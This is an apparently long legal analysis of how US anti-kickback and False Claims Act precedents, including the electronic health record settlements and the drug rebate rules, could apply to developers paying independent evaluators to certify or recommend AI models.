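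The Second Circuit's *U.S. ex rel. D.O. Stephen Sisselman v. Zocdoc, Inc* (2025) came out on the same day, 14 April. Zocdoc runs a website where patients find and book doctors. According to the description of the suit in Bloomberg Law's *Zocdoc Gets New York Doctor’s Kickback Referral Suit Thrown Out* (2024), doctors pay an annual fee to be listed and a separate fee for each new patient who books. Stephen Sisselman, a New York doctor suing as a whistleblower, said the per-patient fee was a payment for referrals and that doctors who paid it were more visible on the site.

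Sisselman lost on grounds other than the meaning of "refer". HHS OIG had issued two advisory opinions on Zocdoc's fees. Both concluded that the fees came within the statute's concerns but carried a low risk of fraud, partly because they did not vary directly with the amount of federal health business and paying more did not buy a better place in the search results. In a non-precedential order, the court upheld the dismissal of Sisselman's suit because he had not plausibly alleged that Zocdoc misled HHS OIG or intended to break the law.

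Venable's *Defense-Friendly Anti-Kickback Statute and False Claims Act Marketing and Advertising Decisions* (2025) treats both *Sorensen* and *Zocdoc* as narrowing the statute. *Sorensen* does narrow it, but *Zocdoc* mostly shows that it helps to have a favourable opinion from the regulator before anyone sues.

### Rulings since April 2025

Marketers can still be convicted in some circuits. In June 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions of Quintan Cockerell, who marketed for a Texas pharmacy, and an order that he repay $59.8 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *Drug Marketer's Convictions for Kickback Scheme Upheld on Appeal* (2025), the government had not shown that he dealt directly with the doctor who prescribed the drugs, but the court found enough other evidence for a jury to convict. Kim (2026), in *In a Case of First Impression, Circuit Court Affirms EKRA Conviction*, explains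 that the Ninth Circuit has upheld a conviction for payments to laboratory marketers under a separate kickback law. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Seventh Circuit clarifies Anti-Kickback Statute*, sees a growing split between the circuits over what counts as a referral.

Cases in which doctors are paid still tend to end in convictions. In July the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the convictions of four people who had conspired to pay doctors for referrals. Law360's *11th Circ. Affirms Kickback Convictions For Pain Doc, Salesman* reported that in August the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions of a Florida pain doctor and a salesman who took part in "sham" promotional events for a fentanyl spray.

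A Sixth Circuit case from June 2026 is closer to AI evaluation because it involved paid reviewers. The owner of a medical marketing company said he had relied on his lawyer's advice. AHLA's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Anti-Kickback Statute Conviction* (2026) reports that the court rejected this defence because he had not told the lawyer that the company's physician reviewers were paid per patient instead of by salary. A lawyer advising an AI evaluator would also want to know whether its reviewers are paid per review or by salary.

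### A certificate that the developer needs

If a law forbade developers to sell a frontier model until an evaluator had certified it, the evaluator would be a gatekeeper like Patel. Customers might have chosen the model months earlier without hearing of the evaluator, but they could not buy it until the evaluator signed the certificate.

Suppose the developer pays $50,000 for each version of the model that passes and nothing for a version that fails. This is almost exactly Patel's arrangement, including the recertifications, since a developer that releases a new version every few months would need a new certificate each time. If courts followed *Patel*, neither party could defend itself by proving that the model was safe, or that the evaluator would have passed it without the payment.

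A defence lawyer would reply that the evaluator has not referred anybody. The statute covers referring "an individual to a person", and each of Patel's forms named both a patient and Grand. The judges relied on those names when they answered his argument that he had merely ordered home care in general. A certificate for an AI model names a product but no customer. This objection is serious in a criminal case, because the accused should be able to tell from the text what is forbidden.

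The prosecutor could avoid this problem by using the statute's other paragraph, which covers arranging for or recommending a purchase and does not mention an individual. In *Polin*, the Seventh Circuit had already said that the two paragraphs overlap. But a new law for AI would do better to avoid the word "refer" and forbid paying for a favourable certificate. Otherwise, the courts could spend years interpreting a word that Congress chose with patients in mind.

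The AI case is also worse because developers pick their own evaluators, so the main danger is that an evaluator will try too hard to please. Grand could not choose its patients' doctor, and its main risk was that Patel would hold out for money, as he apparently once did. A danger similar to the one with AI evaluators can arise in health care when the company employs the person who certifies. Bass, Berry & Sims' *False Claims Act Update* describes a hospice medical director who said her employer dismissed her after 43 days for refusing to certify patients as eligible. A court allowed her retaliation claim to proceed under the False Claims Act, which protects people who try to stop fraud on the government. An evaluator that lost a private contract for refusing to issue a certificate would usually have no such claim.

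The White House accord does not seem to create a certificate of this kind, since its reported terms do not stop a company from releasing a model that its auditor has criticised. How close Illinois and the proposed FRONTIER Act come to creating one depends on what each makes conditional on an audit.

### A published report

A report that buyers can read or ignore looks more like Sorensen's faxes. A bank that is choosing a chatbot can read the evaluator's report, run its own tests and buy a different model. The evaluator has usually never met the bank and cannot stop it from buying anything. A ban would also be hard to limit. Many people who write about software take money from software companies, and a law that treated every favourable review as a referral would make a lot of ordinary marketing a felony.

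But the comparison understates the evaluator's influence. In *Sorensen*, doctors trained to judge whether a patient needed a brace reviewed the marketers' orders before Medicare paid, and they turned most of them down. Many buyers of an AI model have no such expert. They can't easily check whether the model would deceive its users or help someone make a pathogen, which is a large part of why they want an outside report. People also discount an advertisement because they know who paid for it, whereas an evaluator's report is valuable to the developer because readers think it is independent.

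Much would depend on what buyers do with the report. If 80 out of 100 companies read a favourable report and then rejected the model, *Sorensen* would probably protect the evaluator. If all 100 bought the model without testing it, because their purchasing rules treat the report as sufficient, their approval would be a formality like that of the doctors in *Polin*. The law is unclear between those extremes.

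At least one health care case involved something like a published endorsement. In the Third Circuit's *United States ex rel. Greenfield v. Medco Health Solutions, Inc.* (2018), Accredo, a pharmacy that delivered clotting medicine to people with haemophilia, had donated roughly $200,000 to $550,000 a year to a charity. That charity funded a second one, whose website listed Accredo as an approved provider and reminded visitors to work with approved providers. When Accredo said it would cut its donation to $175,000, the first charity urged its members to object, and about 75 of them wrote to Accredo. Accredo asked Steve Greenfield, one of its vice presidents, to estimate how much business it would lose because of the cut. He warned that all of its business in that market could be at risk, and Accredo raised the donation back to $350,000. Greenfield later sued Accredo as a whistleblower.

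An AI developer could do the same calculation before cancelling a contract with a well-known evaluator. The trial court never decided whether the donations were kickbacks. It ruled for Accredo because Greenfield had not shown that the donations led any of Accredo's 24 federally insured patients to choose the company.

After *Sorensen*, a published report is probably closer to advertising than to a doctor's signature, at least in the Seventh Circuit. A paid place on a trusted list is harder to classify, because haemophilia patients could use any pharmacy, but Greenfield's estimate suggests that many would have followed the charities' recommendations.

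### Private advice

Suppose a developer pays a specialist to look for weaknesses in a model and shows the results to nobody else. This is ordinary consulting, unlike Patel's signature or an advertisement, because the specialist has not sent the developer a customer or endorsed the model to anyone.

There is still an argument for covering some of this advice, because people inside the company may rely on it. If the board committee that receives an auditor's report under the accord approved every release the auditor was content with, the auditor would have much the same informal influence as the pacemaker salesman. But the committee is not buying the model, and a law that covered every adviser whose client listens would make giving any advice risky. If the worry is that auditors will mislead the board, requiring them to report to it accurately would be a better remedy than a kickback law.

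Paying for advice becomes a problem when the same firm also certifies the model. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million for security advice and $100,000 for a certificate, and both understand that the advisory work will stop if the evaluator doesn't issue the certificate. Under the *Greber* test, the $2 million would be an unlawful payment even if the advice were excellent and the price fair, because one purpose of the payment was to get the certificate. That purpose would be difficult to prove if nobody had written it down, so it may be simpler to forbid firms to certify models they have advised on.

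## Medical software: where the statute can apply as written

When Medicare or Medicaid pays for software, paying someone to recommend that software can already be a crime under the Anti-Kickback Statute. The Justice Department has relied on the statute in settlements with companies that sell electronic health record software, which doctors use to keep patients' charts and write prescriptions. eClinicalWorks and NextGen allegedly paid customers to recommend their products, and Practice Fusion admitted taking money from an opioid maker to promote opioids. All three also allegedly misled the organisations that certified their software. The government did not accuse those certifiers, who are the closest equivalent to AI evaluators in these cases.

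### Paying customers for recommendations

In 2009 Congress set up a programme to pay doctors who replaced paper charts with electronic ones. A doctor could collect up to $43,720 from Medicare over five years, or $63,750 from Medicaid over six, by using certified software and meeting targets for its use. To get certified, a developer had to state that its product met the government's criteria and then pass a test at an accredited laboratory. Few doctors would buy software that didn't qualify them for the money, so the certificate was very valuable to developers.

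The programme also supplied the federal payment that the statute requires. A defence lawyer could have argued that the government was rewarding doctors for using the software rather than for buying it. No court decided this point in the three cases because the companies settled.

eClinicalWorks rewarded existing customers in several ways between 2011 and 2015, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed in May 2017. It paid up to $500 for each doctor who signed a contract after a customer's referral, and up to $250 for talking to a prospective buyer as a reference. It also paid customers to host visits, at rates that rose with the size of the visiting practice. Hosts and references could earn more if the prospect bought the software.

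eClinicalWorks estimated that it paid at least $143,000 for referrals and $248,000 for site visits. It also paid one prominent physician tens of thousands of dollars in "consulting" fees, without a written agreement or a record of the hours worked, while the physician brought in many new customers. The company marked customers who would not speak well of the product as "not referenceable".

The allegations about certification were probably more damaging. The software was supposed to send prescriptions using any code from a standard list of drugs. The test script was available in advance and covered only 16 drugs, so eClinicalWorks allegedly wrote those 16 codes into the software and passed. The certification body retested the product with the same 16 drugs in May 2015, and the software passed again.

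According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, and three employees paid another $80,000 between them. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) called it the Trump administration's largest False Claims Act settlement so far. The whistleblower, a software technician named Brendan Delaney, received about $30 million. In the *eClinicalWorks settlement agreement*, published by Phillips & Cohen, the company denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

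NextGen's reward programme was more generous. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023), a customer who hosted a prospective buyer received credits usually worth 2 percent of the resulting sale, up to $10,000. The customer got nothing if the visitor didn't buy within a few months, and the credits were unrelated to the cost of hosting. Members had to agree to "be a positive showcase". NextGen spent about $1 million on its formal reference and referral programmes between 2011 and 2017, and allegedly also gave customers meals and tickets to sporting events.

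NextGen did not tell prospective buyers that the customers recommending its software would be paid if a sale followed. The government objected that these customers acted as an extension of the sales force while appearing to have no financial interest. A paid evaluator whose report looks independent creates the same problem. Disclosing the payment would help buyers, but it would not in itself be a defence, because the statute also covers payments made openly.

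NextGen allegedly added missing functions to a temporary version of a separate product to pass its certification test in 2013, and did not tell the certifier. The version it later sold to doctors lacked some of those functions. A manager wrote, "It was always hacked to pass." NextGen paid $31 million, half of it restitution. Two whistleblowers who had used the software as nurses in South Carolina's prison system received $5.58 million of that. NextGen denied all the allegations, including the kickbacks, in its *Settlement Agreement* with the Justice Department.

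### Software that took money to promote opioids

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned some of its income by charging drug companies for alerts, which are messages that suggest a test or treatment while a doctor is seeing a patient. In 2016 a maker of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive, agreed to pay Practice Fusion $815,100 for an alert about pain and $144,600 for an analysis of past data.

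The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, does not name the opioid maker. Constantine Cannon's *Catch of the Week* cites a Reuters report that it was Purdue. In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges that included paying Practice Fusion, so the government punished both the payer and the recipient.

Practice Fusion's internal emails leave little doubt that the money was meant to increase the opioid maker's sales. Staff estimated that the alert would bring the opioid maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, but they kept these figures out of the written proposal. "We'll walk the client through the ROI," one employee wrote, meaning the return on investment. Staff also included a study in the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

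The final contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the opioid maker's products. That clause did not protect Practice Fusion, and a similar one would not protect an AI evaluator.

The alert gave doctors a list of treatments that presented opioids as equal alternatives to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Staff at both companies had read new federal guidelines that advised doctors not to start patients on extended-release opioids. Between July 2016 and the spring of 2019, the alert appeared more than 230 million times. Practice Fusion's analysis in December 2016 found that patients on extended-release opioids were the least likely to report that their pain had decreased, although some of them may have started with worse pain.

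Practice Fusion signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a criminal case while the company keeps its promises. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the case was the first criminal action against a company that sells health records software. Practice Fusion was fined $25.4 million and forfeited nearly $1 million.

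The company paid another $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Practice Fusion covers 14 deals for sponsored alerts, along with claims that the company falsely told its certifier that the software met requirements such as letting doctors export their patients' data. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid deal, so the claims about the other 13 deals and the certification remain allegations.

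This case also suggests how the statute could reach some AI developers directly. If a drug company paid the developer of a medical chatbot to make it recommend a drug that Medicare covers, the developer would be in much the same position as Practice Fusion.

### Why the certifiers escaped

The government treated the testing and certification bodies as victims of deception. It based the certification claims on the False Claims Act and used the Anti-Kickback Statute only for the payments to customers and from drug companies. In the government's account, the developer got its certificate by lying to the certifier, and doctors relied on that certificate when they told Medicare or Medicaid that they were using properly certified software. The doctors didn't know this was untrue, but the developer did, so the government said it had caused them to submit false claims. By November 2016, 39,480 health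 care providers using eClinicalWorks had made such statements.

This argument does not depend on who paid the certifier. Developers pay certifiers, and federal rules require a certifier to refund the fee if its own conduct prevents it from finishing the job. The government did not object to such fees in its complaints against eClinicalWorks and NextGen. That is only weak evidence that it considers an ordinary certification fee harmless, because investigators who think a certifier was deceived have no particular reason to ask whether payment also influenced it.

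A certifier of health records also had less room to favour a client than an AI evaluator has. The laboratory had to use government-approved test methods, whereas an AI evaluator and a developer usually negotiate what to test. But developers can prepare for a fixed public test. A ban on kickbacks would have done nothing about the 16 drug codes, because eClinicalWorks could pass without bribing anybody, and keeping some test cases secret would have worked better.

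Certification can also carry over to later versions of a product without new tests. NextGen allegedly got three later versions certified this way by stating that its changes had not harmed any certified function. AI developers release new versions often, so a law that made certificates valuable would pressure them to take the same shortcut.

As part of the settlements, the government required both companies, which had allegedly fooled their certifiers, to hire more outside reviewers. eClinicalWorks had to hire one organisation to assess its software quality systems and another to review its payments to health care providers. Practice Fusion had to hire an overseer that could block any sponsored alert. The software assessor at eClinicalWorks had to send a written report to HHS OIG every six months, whereas the White House accord has the auditor report to the developer's own board.

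### A laboratory that recommends a diagnostic model

None of these cases involved paying a tester for a good report, so the following example is hypothetical. A developer sells a model that looks for early signs of lung cancer in chest scans. Medicare pays hospitals $100 each time they use it on a Medicare patient. A testing laboratory that hospitals regard as independent examines the model and recommends it to them. The developer could pay the laboratory under either of two contracts, one for a flat $200,000 and the other for $200,000 plus $2 for every scan at a hospital that follows the recommendation.

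Medicare already pays for some AI. HeartFlow sells software that uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Medicare has paid hospitals separately for this analysis since 2018, recently about $1,000 per analysis. A payment to induce someone to recommend such a product would therefore have the link to federal health spending that payment for an ordinary AI safety audit lacks.

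| Element | $200,000 flat | $200,000 plus $2 a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Remuneration | Yes | Yes |
| A product that Medicare may pay for | Yes | Yes |
| A recommendation to buy it | Yes | Yes |
| Payment made to induce the recommendation | Only if there is other evidence, such as an inflated price | Very likely, since the bonus depends on hospitals following the advice |
| Knowing and wilful conduct | Hard to show if the laboratory was simply paid to test | Easier to show, especially if the parties hid the bonus |

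The flat fee is probably lawful if $200,000 is a normal price for the work and the laboratory gets it whatever it finds. It might also fit the safe harbour for outside contractors. But if other laboratories would do the same tests for $80,000, the developer has to explain what the other $120,000 was for. A contract that obliged the laboratory to recommend the model would be much worse, because the developer would be paying for the recommendation itself. Under *Greber*, even a fair price is not a complete defence.

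The $2 payment per scan is much harder to defend. Suppose 50 hospitals follow the recommendation and each does 4,000 scans a year with the model. The laboratory then earns an extra $400,000 a year, twice its original fee, without doing any more testing. If it decides not to recommend the model, it gets none of that money. The arrangement resembles NextGen's credits, which a customer received only if the visitor bought the software. Both the laboratory and the developer would risk prosecution.

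The laboratory might reply that it keeps working after hospitals buy the model. If it checks a sample of each hospital's scans for errors, a fee that rises with the number of scans could be reasonable. But then the developer should pay the laboratory for checking the model at any hospital that uses it, including those that bought it without reading the recommendation. Paying only for hospitals that followed the recommendation suggests that the developer is buying the recommendation.

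It could also argue from *Sorensen* that the hospitals made their own decisions. A large hospital's radiologists may try the model for a month and sometimes reject it. This defence would be stronger if most hospitals had ignored the laboratory, as most doctors ignored Sorensen's faxes. But *Sorensen* was about referrals, while this laboratory makes recommendations.

Paying the $2 only on scans of privately insured patients would be a risky way to try to avoid the statute. HHS OIG has long distrusted such carve-outs because a generous payment on private business can be a disguised reward for federal business. A hospital that buys the model is likely to use it on all its patients, so the laboratory's advice would bring in Medicare scans too.

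The link to Medicare weakens quickly for products that are further from the patient's bill. Hospitals buy a lot of software out of the fixed amount that Medicare pays for a patient's stay, and the government could argue that Medicare pays for such software "in part". That argument would be hard to extend to a safety report on a general-purpose model just because a medical company later built a product on it, perhaps without the evaluator's knowledge.

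### When a claim "results from" a kickback

Prosecutors could convict the developer and the laboratory without showing that the $2 changed any hospital's decision. They might have to show that it did to get Medicare's money back, because the appeals courts disagree about when a claim counts as "resulting from" a kickback under the 2010 amendment.

The Third Circuit set out the looser test in 2018, in Greenfield's case against the pharmacy Accredo. The government or whistleblower has to show a link between the kickback and the medical care, but doesn't have to show that the patient would have gone elsewhere without the kickback. Baker Donelson's *First Circuit Requires But-For Causation for FCA Liability Based on AKS Violations* points out that a claim can be false under this test even if the kickback didn't affect anyone's decision.

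The Eighth Circuit in 2022, the Sixth in 2023 and the First in February 2025 adopted a stricter standard, "but-for" causation, which means that the claim would not have been made without the kickback (Foley & Lardner, *Anti-Kickback Statute Premised False Claims Cases*, 2025). In October 2023, the Supreme Court declined to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, leaving the disagreement in place.

In the First Circuit's case, the drug company Regeneron allegedly gave a charity millions of dollars to cover patients' share of the cost of its eye drug Eylea. The judges presumed that "resulting from" has its usual legal meaning and found no good reason in the statute to depart from it. According to Mondaq's *First Circuit Adopts Defense-Friendly But-For Causation Standard for AKS-Predicated FCA Claims*, the government must prove that the kickback actually caused a doctor to treat a patient differently.

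In the testing laboratory example, the difference could be worth millions of dollars. If half the 200,000 scans are for Medicare patients, Medicare pays $10 million a year for them. Under the Third Circuit's test, the government could probably count the full $10 million as damages, because every hospital followed the paid recommendation. Tripled, the damages would be $30 million, plus a separate penalty for each claim.

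Under the but-for test, the developer could first show that 30 of the 50 hospitals would have bought the model anyway. That would leave 20 hospitals, $4 million in Medicare payments and triple damages of $12 million. The developer could then argue that the model had done very well in the tests and that the laboratory would have recommended it without the bonus. If the court agreed, none of the claims would have resulted from the kickback and the government would recover nothing on this theory, although the payment might still be a crime.

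So the government would have to prove that the bonus changed the laboratory's recommendation, that the recommendation changed what hospitals bought, and that the purchase changed what happened to patients. Each would be hard to prove. Investigators might find that a serious criticism was cut from a draft report after the parties agreed on the bonus. Minutes of a hospital's purchasing committee might show that the recommendation was decisive. But without the recommendation, the hospital might have bought a competitor's model and sent Medicare the same bill for $100. It isn't clear how a court would treat that.

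The software settlements show how weak this kind of evidence can be. By eClinicalWorks's own figures, its referral programme brought in only 2.2 to 4.6 percent of its new customers, though site visits and references may have won over some of the others. Some of the referred customers would have bought the software without the $500. It would therefore have been hard to justify a $155 million settlement on the kickbacks alone. The claims about certification were much broader, because a false certificate affected everyone who used the product to claim incentive money.

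Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received its pain alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. This is weak evidence that the alert caused the difference, because it was designed to respond to patients' pain scores, and the doctors who saw it most often probably had more patients in pain. The company had agreed not to contest the facts, so nobody had to separate the alert's effect from the effect of differences between their patients.

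The but-for reading seems to fit the words "resulting from" better, and tripling the value of claims that the kickback never affected would be harsh. But this reading makes the 2010 amendment a poor tool against paid recommendations. A bought report does harm because nobody knows what an honest one would have said, yet this reading requires the government to prove it. An AI law would avoid the problem if it set a fixed penalty for paying the bonus, regardless of what the evaluator would otherwise have written.

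Government lawyers have been trying to avoid the but-for test. Hospitals and doctors promise to comply with the Anti-Kickback Statute when they enrol in Medicare, and the government argues that a claim which breaks this promise is false whether or not the kickback changed anyone's treatment. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports in its 2026 overview that courts have let such arguments proceed even where the government could not prove but-for causation. ArentFox Schiff's *Regeneron Court Permits Government to Pursue False Certification Theory* describes how the government switched to this theory after losing on causation in the First Circuit.

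Akin Gump's *Circuit Split Regarding But-For Causation in False Claims Act/Anti-Kickback Act Cases* (2025) explains the continuing dispute over whether the law offers this second route. The route would also fit the laboratory example awkwardly, because the hospitals took no kickback and may never have heard of the $2. The government would have to argue that the developer caused them to break a promise they thought they were keeping.

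Whistleblowers started the cases against eClinicalWorks and NextGen, and their right to bring such suits is also being challenged. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the constitutionality of whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act on 1 September 2026, but it left other constitutional objections undecided. Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expects the losing side to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

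### Who pays to certify clinical AI

Hospitals have few places to get an independent opinion on an AI product. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many diagnostic models before companies can sell them, but a hospital also wants to know whether a model will work on its own patients and keep working. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, proposed a network of "assurance labs" to test models. The developer would be the natural customer, since it needs a good report to sell its product.

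The coalition's 2024 draft rules for certifying these laboratories required them to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Republican members of the House of Representatives still objected that some coalition members build AI products themselves and could gain influence over the testing of competitors' products. That concern applies no matter who pays the fee. A hospital system that sells its own diagnostic model has a reason to be strict with a rival's, and a kickback law would not cover that conflict because it need not involve any payment.

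In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on how hospitals should use AI, including governance, privacy, monitoring for errors and staff training. They said a voluntary certification would follow. It would assess how a hospital manages its AI, not the quality of any particular model. A certified hospital could therefore still use a bad model, though it should be more likely than an uncertified one to notice the problem.

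Hospitals pay the Joint Commission for accreditation, much as AI developers pay their auditors. Accreditation is very valuable to hospitals because it lets them satisfy Medicare's conditions without a separate routine government inspection. This makes the Joint Commission a little like Kamal Patel, whose signature let a company bill Medicare. But the Joint Commission does not authorise care for a named patient, and its ordinary fee pays for an inspection, so the statute is unlikely to be used against it.

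Critics worry more about consulting. An affiliate of the Joint Commission sells advice to hospitals, including hospitals the Commission inspects. The Joint Commission says a firewall separates the two businesses. Even if the firewall works perfectly, hospitals may believe that buying the advice will help them pass inspection, and the organisation as a whole earns more when they believe this.

In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed barring accreditors from selling consulting to a hospital before its first inspection or during the 12 months before a repeat inspection. The proposal would also keep inspectors away from hospitals in which they have an interest. Hospitals would still choose and pay their own accreditors. The agency had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025, and the usual three-year limit for doing so runs out in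 February 2027.

Accreditors have a reasonable objection to a complete ban on consulting, since they know the standards well and a small hospital may struggle to find equally good advice elsewhere. The 12-month gap is a compromise that suits hospitals, which typically go about three years between full inspections. But an AI developer that releases a new version every few months would always be within a year of its next certificate, so the same rule would stop its certifier from ever selling it advice.

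## Drug rebates and the design of exemptions

A kickback law for AI evaluation would need exemptions, because developers have to pay evaluators. The obvious models are the Anti-Kickback Statute's exemptions for discounts and for payments to outside contractors. The discount exemption would be a poor choice, since it would mostly protect evaluators who cut their prices to win clients. The contractor exemption fits much better, though it would need an extra condition about the evaluator's findings. Drug rebates are a good test of both, because regulators tried to move drug companies from the discount exemption to the contractor one.

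### What counts as a discount

The safe harbour for discounts builds on the exemption that Congress wrote in 1977. In the eCFR text, a discount is a reduction in what a buyer pays for an item or service in an arm's-length deal, meaning one in which each side looks after its own interests. The buyer's duties depend on how the government pays it:

- A health plan that has agreed to bear the financial risk of its members' care generally doesn't have to report the discount.
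- A hospital that files yearly cost reports must earn the discount on purchases of the same item within one financial year. It must claim the discount that year or the next, and report it in full.
- A doctor or other buyer who bills the government for the item must get the discount at the time of sale, or have the terms of a rebate in writing by then.

The seller usually has to show the discount on the invoice and remind the buyer to report it.

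A rebate is a discount that the buyer receives later, on terms the seller fixed and disclosed in writing at the first purchase. Suppose a manufacturer sells a clinic heart monitors at $1,000 each and promises in the contract to return 10 percent if the clinic buys 100 that year. A $10,000 cheque in December can then be a protected rebate, but it would not qualify without the earlier promise, because it might be a reward for something else.

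Cash counts as a discount only if it is a rebate of this kind. A seller generally can't give away one product to get a buyer to purchase another, or offer a lower price to private insurers but not to Medicare. Payment for services under a contractor's agreement doesn't count as a discount, so a company can't protect a consulting fee by calling it a rebate.

### Following the money in a drug rebate

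Medicare covers most pharmacy drugs through Part D, in which private insurers sell government-subsidised plans. An insurer usually hires a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) to negotiate with manufacturers and run its formulary, the list of drugs the plan covers. Manufacturers pay rebates to get their drugs onto the list or into a favourable place on it. *The Private Label Biosimilar Paradox in Medicare Part D* (Novotny and Platt, 2026) puts the three largest PBMs' share of prescription volume at roughly 80 percent, so a bad place on their lists can ruin a drug's sales.

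Suppose two drugs treat the same condition equally well. Drug A has a list price of $500 a month, and its manufacturer pays a $200 rebate if the formulary favours the drug. The benefit manager keeps $20 of the rebate and passes $180 to the insurer. Drug B costs $280 a month and has no rebate. Patients pay 25 percent of the price at the pharmacy. These figures are invented and leave out pharmacy and wholesaler margins.

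| Monthly cost | Price at the pharmacy | Patient pays | Insurer pays, after any rebate | Benefit manager keeps | Manufacturer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A with the rebate | $500 | $125 | $195 | $20 | $300 |
| Drug B | $280 | $70 | $210 | $0 | $280 |
| Drug A with the $200 taken off at the pharmacy | $300 | $75 | $225 | $0 | $300 |

With the rebate, drug A costs $40 a month more in total than drug B. But the insurer saves $15 by favouring drug A and the benefit manager earns $20, so both have a reason to put it first. The patient pays $55 more and probably never hears about the $200. Drug B's manufacturer might also decide to raise its list price and start paying rebates.

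The $180 looks like an ordinary discount, because the insurer pays less. The $20 is harder to defend, because it doesn't lower what anyone pays for the drug and looks more like a payment for a good place on the list. The benefit manager is then in much the same position as an AI evaluator, because both take money from a company whose product they are supposed to judge for someone else.

### The 2020 rebate rule

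In February 2019 the first Trump administration proposed to remove rebates like these from the discount safe harbour. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Fraud and Abuse; Removal of Safe Harbor Protection for Rebates* (2020) explains why. Patients who pay a percentage of a drug's price usually pay it on a figure close to the list price, as in the example. Rebates can reward manufacturers for raising that price, and can lead plans to choose expensive drugs with large rebates over cheaper ones. The system was also secretive, and a 2011 evaluation had found that some insurers knew little about the rebate contracts their own benefit managers had negotiated.

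The proposal covered rebates to Part D insurers, Medicaid managed care plans, and the benefit managers working for either. Manufacturers could still offer discounts under a new safe harbour if patients received them in full at the pharmacy. A second safe harbour would protect flat fees that manufacturers paid benefit managers for actual services.

The last row of the table shows why the plan appealed to patients but worried insurers. When the $200 is taken off at the pharmacy, a patient on drug A saves $50 a month. The benefit manager loses $20, and the insurer pays $30 more, most of which it would recover through its members' premiums. Drug B is now cheaper for the patient and the insurer, so the insurer has a good reason to favour it.

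The main objection to the rule was that it would raise premiums. Insurers lower their Medicare bids by the amount they expect to receive in rebates, which reduces premiums for everyone in the plan. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CBO*, the government subsidised 74.5 percent of Part D premiums, so it would bear much of any increase. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the rule would raise federal spending by $177 billion between 2020 and 2029.

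The CBO thought manufacturers would probably offer discounts at the pharmacy rather than lower their list prices. It expected them to withhold 15 percent of existing rebates, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin rebate rule to cost $177B, Congressional Budget Office says*. It also expected lower pharmacy prices to lead people to use more drugs. The Hospitalist reported that some patients would save more on their drugs than they lost in higher premiums, while people who used few drugs, or drugs without large rebates, would lose overall. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, added in *CBO* that drug companies' profits would grow.

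HHS replied that other government-commissioned estimates showed the rule saving nearly $100 billion. The two figures differ by about $277 billion, which suggests that nobody could predict very well how manufacturers and insurers would respond. In *Proposed Safe Harbor Regulation* (2018), written before the proposal came out, Medicare's forecasters at the CMS Office of the Actuary had already warned that the rule would significantly alter payments across the drug market.

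The administration dropped the proposal in July 2019, soon after the CBO's estimate (Siddiqui and Wasserstein 2020, *OIG Finalizes Safe Harbor Amendments Relating to Rebates*). A year later, President Trump ordered HHS to finish it and the health secretary to confirm publicly that the rule was not projected to raise federal spending, premiums or patients' total costs. The secretary confirmed this despite the official estimates, and HHS published the final rule on 30 November 2020. The rule withdrew protection from Part D rebates and created both new safe harbours but, unlike the proposal, left rebates to Medicaid plans protected.

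The withdrawal has never taken effect. The benefit managers' trade association sued in January 2021, and court orders and a review by the Biden administration moved the effective date to 2023, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Action to Delay Effective Date Consistent With Congressionally Enacted Moratorium* (2023). Congress then postponed the rule three times, to 2026, 2027 and 1 January 2032. The eCFR still prints the suspended paragraphs alongside the ones in force, so a reader could easily mistake them for current law.

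Congress had a financial reason to keep postponing the rule. Budget forecasts assumed that it would take effect and cost about $196 billion over ten years, so each delay counted as a saving even though the rule had never cost anything. Kirschenbaum (2022), in *Gun Violence Reduction Law Further Extends Moratorium on Trump-Era Rebate Rule*, describes this as a convenient way for Congress to pay for other priorities. *House Group Requests President Biden Fully Repeal Rebate Rule*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, puts the total at nearly $200 billion. The bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act, which led to the last delay, would originally have blocked the rule permanently, but procedural obstacles prevented that. Gilberg (2023), in *Pills, Bills, and Capitol Hill*, argues that HHS should reconsider the rule anyway, because the Act went further in reforming Medicare's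 drug prices.

This history weakens the case for leaving exemptions to an agency. HHS could rewrite a safe harbour without Congress, but couldn't make the change last once an industry had built its prices around the old one. An AI law would probably involve much less public money, so Congress would have less reason to use it to offset other spending. Evaluators and developers would still fight to keep any exemption they had come to rely on, which is a reason to start with narrow ones.

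### Flat fees for benefit managers from 2028

In February 2026 Congress took a different approach in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, a government spending law. According to Hall Render's *Federal PBM Reform Is Here* (2026), benefit managers may earn only flat-dollar service fees for their work on Part D drugs from 1 January 2028. The fees can't depend on drug prices, rebates or a drug's place on the formulary. Benefit managers must also pass every rebate to the insurer. Crowell's *Consolidated Appropriations Act Introduces Sweeping Reforms for Pharmacy Benefit Managers* adds that the fees must be at fair market value, for itemised services that the benefit manager actually performed.

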